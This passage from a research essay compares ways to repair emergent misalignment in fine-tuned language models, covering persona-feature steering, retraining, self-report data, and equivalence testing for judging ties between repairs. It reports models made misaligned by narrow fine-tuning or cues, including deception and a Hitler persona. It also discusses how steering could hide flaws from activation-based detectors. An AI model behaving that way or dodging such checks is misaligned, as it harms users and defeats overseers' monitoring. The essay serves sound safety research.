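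2. Rank the features by how much their activity had increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one, to see whether it could make the original model misbehave and the misaligned models behave.
4. Read the texts that activated the strongest features, to work out what they represented.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. These interventions tested the mechanistic diagnosis causally, but steering was uneven as a repair. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code but removed less of it in a model trained on bad legal information. Kaczér and colleagues put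 the overall reduction at around 85%.

The researchers also fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct examples, without using the feature they had found. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. After the same amount of training on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. Blind retraining therefore reversed most of the broad misbehaviour with about 2% as many examples as the 6,000 in the bad dataset. A blind team would have needed very little data in this case, although proponents of mechanistic repair expect it to help most when data are scarce.

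The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every type of misbehaviour declined, but some did not return fully to its original level within 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment. The flaw they studied was known, easy to measure, and produced by a short period of fine-tuning.

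Their diagnosis was more useful for detection. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active, but the standard test found misalignment only at higher proportions. A developer could use such a signal to decide when to check the data or retrain, so a diagnosis can have value even if retraining is the better repair.

#### A more effective feature

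OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives better evidence that a diagnosis can improve a mechanistic repair. The original study looked at features that became more active after bad training, while the follow-up examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest drop was linked to the start of the model's replies and to clear, practical advice. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

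The ranking had put this feature first before anyone steered with it, so its success was probably not just luck among 1,000 attempts. But the ranking was a poor guide to the other nine features that worked best, which were between 66th and 950th on the list. A possible side effect to check is that the repaired model writes duller stories, since steering towards the assistant feature made answers more neutral and practical, while steering away made them more creative and whimsical.

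*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features brought the rate of misalignment in misaligned models nearly back to normal, and raised it in sound models to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

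Removing a single direction isn't always enough. In a small 2026 experiment, a Qwen model that had learned to give bad medical advice answered 3 of 36 questions safely. Removing one direction raised this to 10. Copying the activations of 17 attention heads from the original model raised it to 27, close to the original's 30. Adding a few safe example answers to the prompt raised it to 23 without using the model's internals, but left nine unsafe answers, compared with one after copying. The experimenter did not try retraining. Copying also requires the original model, which a team in a repair contest would not have.

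### Training on a model's descriptions of itself

Researchers can also use a theory about the flaw to choose training data, without looking at activations. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, researchers repeatedly asked misaligned models "Who are you?", and most gave varied and often false answers. This led them to suspect that bad training disrupts how consistently a model describes and recognises itself.

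To test a defence based on this idea, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment. They mixed the original model's answers to questions about itself into the training data. These self-reports reduced average misalignment more than ordinary harmless data did, and more than inoculation with a prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil. Self-reports and inoculation helped on mostly different tests, and combining them worked better than either alone. With the combination, the model still learned some of the unpopular preferences, though less strongly than without a defence.

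The comparison with inoculation was uneven because, at the highest proportion, self-reports added 50% more training examples and inoculation added none. The comparison with ordinary interleaving was fairer because both used the same amounts of data. The advantage was also limited to one main dataset. The defence worked less well on insecure code, where GPT-4.1's answers about its identity had stayed mostly accurate. The researchers take this as support for their theory, since there was less disruption to prevent.

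The same study tested whether the theory helps with models that are already misaligned. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to recognise its own writing, using 2,000 examples, and compared this with training on the same amount of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 with all four datasets, compared with 0.03 for the original model. The theory gave no advantage on GPT-4.1, and on a Qwen model the self-recognition data worked worst.

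However, not every harmless dataset reversed the flaw. When the researchers trained Qwen models to count words, misalignment fell in the two models whose word counting had worsened during training on bad data, but not in the third, which had been trained on bad medical advice and had become better at counting words. The researchers suggest that retraining works by restoring abilities that the bad data damaged. Three datasets are too few to establish this, but a blind team could use the idea by testing which skills a flawed model has lost before choosing its data.

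The study also included something close to a sham control. In one version of the self-recognition data, the researchers assigned the answers at random, so the model could learn the format but not how to recognise its own writing. Training on this version increased misalignment in both models they could test. The correct answers therefore mattered, but the difference between the two versions may overstate how much they helped, because the random answers did harm.

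### Which arms had a diagnosis?

These experiments are easy to describe as contests between interpretability and ordinary training, but most of the methods don't fit neatly on either side.

| Method | Information it uses | Claim about the flaw's cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random interleaving | None about the flaw | None |
| KL penalty | The original model's outputs | None |
| Selected interleaving | Outputs of sound and misaligned models | None, though it finds answers that become less probable |
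| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | The bad data teach that trait |
| Self-report interleaving | The model's descriptions of itself | Bad training disrupts the model's character |
| Preventive steering | Activations of the sound model | A direction for the trait carries the misbehaviour |
| Steering with persona features | Activations before and after bad training | Particular features produce the misbehaviour |

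Only the last method clearly counts as mechanistic repair, because the researchers identified the features in the flawed models and tested them by intervention. Selected interleaving is closer to a behavioural diagnosis, because it needs the probabilities that models assign to words but no information about how the models compute them. To measure what the selection contributes, an experimenter would compare selected interleaving with random interleaving that uses the same filter for refusals.

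Preventive steering is harder to classify. A researcher can build the vector from two system prompts before any bad training, without examining a misaligned model. Choosing "evil" still assumes that emergent misalignment is a shift along this direction in the network. Steering may work because this assumption is true, or because adding almost any large vector limits what the weights learn. The improvement in Faroese, a task unrelated to evil, is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

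Kaczér and colleagues did not test a sham vector to separate these explanations. They could have used a random direction of the same length, or a vector for an unrelated trait such as humour. If the "evil" vector prevented much more misalignment than either, that would show that its content matters. Nadaf tested random directions and found that they had no effect, but in that experiment directions were removed during training, not added. Concept ablation fine-tuning also removes unwanted directions during training, and neither comparison of preventive steering included it.

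OpenAI's results suggest a more direct test of repair. Three teams could start with the same GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. One would steer it with the assistant feature, another would retrain it on 10, 30 or 120 examples of secure code, and a third would steer it with a feature chosen at random from the same list of 1,000. The evaluation would include prompts with coding cues, which might bring back misbehaviour that either repair had hidden, and requests for stories, where steering with the assistant feature might do damage.

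## What a win, a loss or a tie would show

The proposed GPT-4o contest between steering with the assistant feature and retraining on secure code could easily end with similar scores. Suppose a scorer asks each repaired model 200 held-out questions, and the steered model gives 6 bad answers (3%) while the retrained model gives 14 (7%). If the two repairs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so a paper might report "no significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean a tie even though the steered model gave fewer than half as many bad answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, so steering might have no advantage or a very large one.

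Reading a non-significant result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

### How to demonstrate a tie

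No experiment can prove that two repairs are exactly equal. It can show that any difference between them is too small to matter, provided the experimenter has said in advance how small that is. This limit is the margin, Δ. If d is the true difference between the arms' failure rates, the experimenter tries to reject two possibilities:

- d is at least Δ, so one arm is meaningfully worse.
- d is at most −Δ, so the other arm is meaningfully worse.

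The result is a tie if two one-sided tests, a method known as TOST, reject both a difference of −Δ or less and a difference of Δ or more, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

The table shows some invented results with a margin of 3 points. The difference is the blind arm's failure rate minus the mechanistic arm's.

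| Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | −1.3 to 2.3 | Tie |
| 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Tie, with a real but negligible difference |
| 7.0 | 5.0 to 9.0 | 4.6 to 9.4 | Mechanistic win by more than the margin |
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Real difference, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 4.0 | 0.4 to 7.6 | −0.3 to 8.3 | Undetermined |

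The GPT-4o example belongs in the last row. The preventive steering and selected interleaving that Kaczér and colleagues tested also belong there, because the two methods reduced misalignment by similar amounts in single training runs.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, researchers use a margin of 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

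A developer could derive a margin from costs. Suppose a diagnosis adds $15,000 to the cost of a repair, the model will handle 100,000 relevant requests, and each failure costs $5. The diagnosis then pays for itself only if it prevents at least 3,000 failures, which means lowering the failure rate by 3 percentage points.

Sometimes researchers have to use their judgement to choose a margin. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points, or 8 of 160 test items, to check whether further training had changed a model's accuracy. The researchers set it before the main run and acknowledged that it was not based on an outside standard. Setting the margin early matters because it can determine whether a result counts as a tie. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route text among specialised sub-networks.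 Five pairs tied with a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction loss, and all ten tied with a margin of 0.03.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, an ICML 2026 study, used a margin of 3 points. It tested whether inoculation prompting works as well on models pretrained on data curated for alignment as on a model pretrained on unfiltered data. The effects matched within 3 points at all three prompt strengths. With strong prompts, emergent misalignment fell from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. A margin of 3 points is generous when the whole reduction is about 7 points, because a prompt that worked little more than half as well on one model could still have passed. However, the final rates were much closer than the margin required.

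The same caution applies when comparing two repairs. If one fails 5% of the time and the other 7.9%, they are tied under a 3-point margin, even though the second fails 58% more often.

### How many answers a tie needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, which researchers use to plan clinical trials, give a formula for the number of observations in each arm:

n = 2 × f × π(100 − π) / Δ²,

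where π is the failure rate expected in both arms, in per cent, and f depends on how much risk of error the experimenter accepts. For a 5% risk of declaring a false tie and a 90% chance of detecting a true one, f is (1.645 + 1.645)² ≈ 10.82. The number 1.645 is how many standard errors leave 5% in one tail of a bell curve. It appears once for the 5% risk and once because the two tests share the 10% chance of missing a true tie.

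With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 3 points,

n = 2 × 10.82 × 5 × 95 / 9 ≈ 1,140.

Each arm therefore needs about 1,140 independent answers, nearly six times as many as in the GPT-4o example. A margin of 1 point would require about 10,300. The formula also assumes that the repairs are exactly equal. If one fails 5% of the time and the other 6%, they still tie under the original margin, but each arm needs about 2,200 answers for the same chance of showing it.

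A developer who only wants to know whether it is safe to skip the diagnosis just has to show that blind retraining is no more than 3 points worse. They don't have to rule out that it is much better, so they need one test instead of two, and about 900 answers per arm.

Collateral damage needs its own margin, usually a much smaller one, because sound requests far outnumber flawed ones. If both repairs break 1% of good answers, it takes about 8,600 sound requests per arm to show that their break rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

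#### Repeated answers and single training runs

Asking eight questions 143 times each would produce 1,144 answers, but these would give far less information than 1,144 independent answers, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found signs of this on the 24 standard misalignment prompts, where certain questions scored as safer across several misaligned models built from the same original model.

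If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, then k questions with m answers each are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,144 answers are worth 39. Asking each question a million times would raise this only to 40. At ρ = 1 they are worth eight, one per question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make this adjustment from the data. With very few questions even the adjusted intervals are doubtful, and *Position* (2025) advises against intervals based on the bell curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

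*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates based on 1,344 answers for each model, eight to each of 168 prompts. At ρ = 0.2, these would be worth about 560 independent answers. That was ample for the paper's purpose of confirming that the models were misaligned, but it would be too few to demonstrate a tie within a 3-point margin. Comparing the two repairs question by question on the same questions helps because it cancels out differences in difficulty that affect both, but it doesn't help with questions that happen to suit one repair.

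Results also vary by chance between training runs. A thousand well-chosen questions can measure one repaired model precisely, but the result is weak evidence about the method if another random seed would have produced a model that behaves differently. Domingues and colleagues trained one model for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, and they caution that their uncertainty estimates therefore miss this variation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, instruction-following improved by similar amounts across seeds, but the average misalignment rate combined runs that had turned out qualitatively different.

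By the same formula, each arm needs about 2 × 10.82 × s² / Δ² runs, where s is the standard deviation of the failure rate between runs and Δ is the margin, both in points. For s = 2 and a 3-point margin, that is about ten runs, however many questions each model answers. A value of 2 is realistic, since the eight runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* had standard deviations of 2.28 and 1.56 points on two tasks. That paper reports one confidence interval over runs and another over test items, and a repair experiment should do the same. More runs would not show whether a tie on one flaw holds for other flaws.

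### Why two repairs might tie

Even a well-demonstrated tie can have several causes, and some of them have little to do with whether the diagnosis was any good.

Two repairs can tie because both are close to perfect. When Bolla and colleagues trained LoRA on their damaged BERT, it answered 97.40% of the questions correctly after 25 steps. Repairing the weights first could have added at most 2.6 points, so it could not have won by a 3-point margin. It scored 96.36%. An experimenter can avoid this by running a pilot to check that the blind arm's failure rate is well above the margin. If it isn't, the experimenter can use harder inputs, fewer examples or less training. Two bad repairs can also tie. Steering and fine-tuning each corrected only 14 of 195 failures on reworded mathematics problems in Qwen2.5-7B.

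The test may be too crude to tell a better repair from a worse one. If the scoring program misjudges a quarter of all answers at random, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 2.5 and passes as a tie. Careless scoring makes it harder for researchers to find a difference, which is what they are looking for in an ordinary experiment, but in an equivalence test they are looking for a tie, so it makes their result easier to get.

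The remedy is to include a repair known to be worse and check that the scorer detects the difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* has such a control, a differently designed model that scored clearly apart from the tied ones on the same measurements. For a planted flaw, the experimenter can make one by mixing the flawed weights with the original weights until the model's failure rate is, say, 5 percentage points higher than that of the repairs. If the scorer can't distinguish this model from the repairs, a tie between the repairs isn't evidence that they work equally well.

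Both teams may have found the same fix, as probably happened on SmolLM2, where the editor and black-box search left the same weight error. To check, the experimenter can compare the two changes to the weights, A and B, by calculating

similarity = (A · B) / (size of A × size of B),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Different weight changes can have the same effect on behaviour, so it is also worth comparing individual answers. If each repair fails on 50 of 1,000 questions for unrelated reasons, they should share only two or three failures. If they share 45, they are probably doing much the same thing, or the 45 questions are hard for any model, which the unrepaired model's answers may help to settle. A shared fix means that nobody needed the diagnosis to find it. The next experiment should choose a flaw that the shared tool doesn't already fit.

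Another cause is that the failing examples already contained the information in the diagnosis. If the smaller number has more digits in every example of the 9.11 error, the blind team can see the pattern, and training will probably pick it up even if the team doesn't. In this case, Pando's formula sets the possible gain from a tool at zero. The experimenter can test for this by repeating the contest with 120 failing examples, then 20, then five. If the mechanistic team pulls ahead with fewer examples, the diagnosis was informative, but the larger sets of examples had made it redundant.

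#### Equal scores, different models

The repairs may also behave differently on untested inputs. Dubiński and colleagues' work on cues shows how small the difference between tested and untested inputs can be. In a variant of their Hitler experiment, the training prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might have. After training, the model called itself Hitler 90% of the time with the full prompt, but never without the prompt or with only the word "well-known" removed. Some other prompts produced no Hitler answers but clearly increased other kinds of misaligned answers, which a scorer counting only Hitler answers would have missed.

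A single misalignment rate has the same weakness. Domingues and colleagues found that bad fine-tuning changes several behaviours by different amounts, and that deception rises especially consistently. Two repairs with equal totals might therefore leave different kinds of misconduct, so an experimenter should report each kind separately. It also takes little effort to run both repaired models on tens of thousands of unlabelled prompts and have people mark only the answers that differ in substance. If their answers rarely differ across a wide range of prompts, the tie is more credible.

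### How each side would read a tie

A sceptic would say that if two methods work equally well, developers should use the one that takes fewer resources and stop diagnosing flaws. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that safety can make significant progress without mechanistic understanding, and a series of ties would support their argument.

This reading is right as long as the tie covers everything the developer cares about. On SmolLM2's Test B, which used unfamiliar sentences, LoRA averaged 75.52% and the editor's repair averaged 75.00%, but the LoRA model was far worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who needed the model for other tasks would not consider the two repairs equivalent, and a method that requires a second repair may not save resources overall. Mechanistic repair also doesn't always take more resources than retraining, so a tie between steering and a large retraining run could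 favour steering on the sceptic's own principle.

A proponent of diagnosis might object that the contest was held where diagnosis matters least, because both teams had plenty of failing examples. Developers also worry about failures that have not happened yet, which give them no examples to train on. The objection is fair for some diagnoses, such as an "evil" vector, which a researcher can build from two system prompts before any model has misbehaved. But many diagnostic methods start from failures. Basu and colleagues needed missed hazards to calculate their steering direction, and tracing an error through the layers requires an error, so neither method can be used before failures occur.

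To test whether a diagnosis carries information beyond the examples, the experimenter could divide a flaw into several kinds of failure, such as errors in comparing prices, dates or race times, and hide one kind from everyone, including the diagnosticians. If the mechanistic repair then corrects the hidden kind better than blind retraining does, the diagnosis carried such information.

Proponents also say that a diagnosis gives people a reason to trust a repair, because they know why it works. A developer might reasonably prefer a repair they understand to an equally good one that nobody can explain. However, a false explanation can be just as reassuring. If the understanding is real, it should help the team predict where its repair will fail. Before the hidden tests, each team could state the probability that its repaired model will fail on each of 50 groups of prompts, and the scorer could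 then average the squared errors of those forecasts. If the team with a diagnosis forecasts no better than its rival, the diagnosis has made it more confident without helping it predict failures. The claim needs this test because tools for reading activations didn't improve an agent's predictions in the CHIVE study.

### Keeping interpretability as an independent check

A tie could also be a reason not to manipulate the model's internals. The earlier objection to preventive steering was that a repair which manipulates the activations makes them less trustworthy as an independent check on the model.

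If a team subtracts a sycophancy direction from the activations and then checks the model with a probe for that direction, the probe will read low even if the model still flatters users by some other route. Something similar may have happened in the BLOCK-EM experiment, where anyone watching only the penalised features would probably have missed the misalignment that later returned. Retraining on examples and changing prompts don't directly target the readings of a probe or any other detector that reads the activations, so those readings remain something like a held-out test.

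*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* provides some evidence that a prompt-based repair leaves useful signals in place, because activations still predicted which prompts would bring the suppressed behaviour back. The argument also depends on mechanistic repairs destroying such signals, and testing that requires a direct comparison.

To test the argument that steering makes hidden flaws harder to detect than retraining does, researchers could prepare 20 retrained models and 20 steered ones. Half of each group would be fully repaired, and the other half would still show the flaw when given a certain cue. A detector would then try to tell the sound models from the flawed ones without using the cue. If it sorted the retrained models well and the steered ones little better than chance, the argument would be right, and developers should count the loss of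 this check as a disadvantage of steering. If it sorted both groups equally well, the argument would fail.

The strength of this argument also depends on how a team builds and uses its detectors, whichever kind of repair it chooses. A team that makes 100 blind repairs and submits the one with the best detector reading can no longer use that detector as an independent check, and neither can a team that uses it to steer a repair. A mechanistic team can preserve some independence by having different people build a new detector after the repair, from different layers and data. The argument is strongest for a developer who has only one good detector and would otherwise use it to design the repair.

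### Reading a win or a loss

A mechanistic win, like a loss, can have several causes. Comparing the arms with real and sham reports helps to separate these causes, because teams in both arms use the same editing tool.

| Mechanistic against blind repair | Real against sham report | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | The diagnosis helped, and the repair beat ordinary practice |
| Win | Tie | The tool is better than retraining, whatever the report says |
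| Tie | Win | The diagnosis made up for a weaker tool |
| Tie | Tie | The content of the diagnosis made no difference with this tool |
| Loss | Win | The diagnosis was informative, but the tool was worse than retraining |
| Loss | Tie | The diagnosis, the tool or both were at fault |

Only the top row supports mechanistic repair as its proponents describe it, and even that support depends on whether the flaw was planted or natural. A win on planted flaws may depend on the traces that narrow training leaves, or on damage that happens to suit the tool. Projection undid most of the damage that Bolla and colleagues planted by hand but achieved almost nothing on flaws caused by ordinary training. When they tried it on undamaged models, SmolLM2 showed no repetitive failures on the diagnostic prompts, so the method had no bad answers to contrast with good ones. A win should therefore count as evidence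 about natural flaws only after someone has repeated it on a fair sample of them.

The blind arm also needs checking after a win. Fine-tuning lost to specialised editing methods for years, partly because researchers had set it up badly. Someone who expects blind retraining to win could tune that arm within the same budget, and the experimenter could then see whether the gap remains.

After a loss, the experimenter mainly needs to find out whether the diagnosis was wrong or the team had no good way to act on it. If the flaw was planted, the experimenter can tell the editing team exactly where the damage is. If the team still does badly, the editing tool is at fault. This is plausible even with a partly correct diagnosis, since one of the recipes for repairing Pythia chose both damaged layers and still scored 0%. If the flaw is natural, the experimenter can give the same report to a team that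 retrains. If that team beats ordinary blind retraining, the diagnosis was useful and the mistake was the decision to edit. The original loss would then be evidence against that particular method, but it wouldn't show that studying the internals is pointless.

### How far a result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result should matter to people who start with different views. Let H be the claim that diagnoses improve repairs of natural flaws by more than 3 points. Then

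odds of H after the result = odds of H before × P(result if H is true) / P(result if H is false).

Suppose a sceptic gives H a probability of 20% and an optimist gives it 80%, so their odds are 0.25 and 4. They agree that in a sensitive experiment on several natural flaws, a tie would have a 10% chance if H is true and a 70% chance if H is false. After a tie, the optimist's odds are 4 × 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57, or a probability of 36%. The table gives this and some other cases, all based on invented probabilities.

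| Result | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Sceptic, from 20% | Optimist, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie in a sensitive experiment | 10% | 70% | 3% | 36% |
| Tie with both arms near perfect | 60% | 80% | 16% | 75% |
| Undetermined result | 50% | 60% | 17% | 77% |
| Win on natural flaws | 60% | 5% | 75% | 98% |
| Win on planted flaws only | 60% | 40% | 27% | 86% |

The tie in a sensitive experiment shifts the optimist by 44 points, from confident to doubtful, but the sceptic by only 17, because the sceptic expected it. A tie near the ceiling or an undetermined result, which many papers report as "no difference", should hardly change either view. A win on natural flaws would change the sceptic's mind the most.

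The optimist could object that a tie was quite likely even if H is true, perhaps because the failing examples contained so much information about the flaw. If that chance were 40% instead of 10%, the optimist would be 70% confident in H after the tie. This objection may be sound, but it is also easy to invent after seeing the result. Both people should therefore write down these chances, and any feature of the design that would make a tie uninformative, when the experimenter publishes the plan. An optimist who thinks 120 failing examples are too many can ask for 20 at that point.
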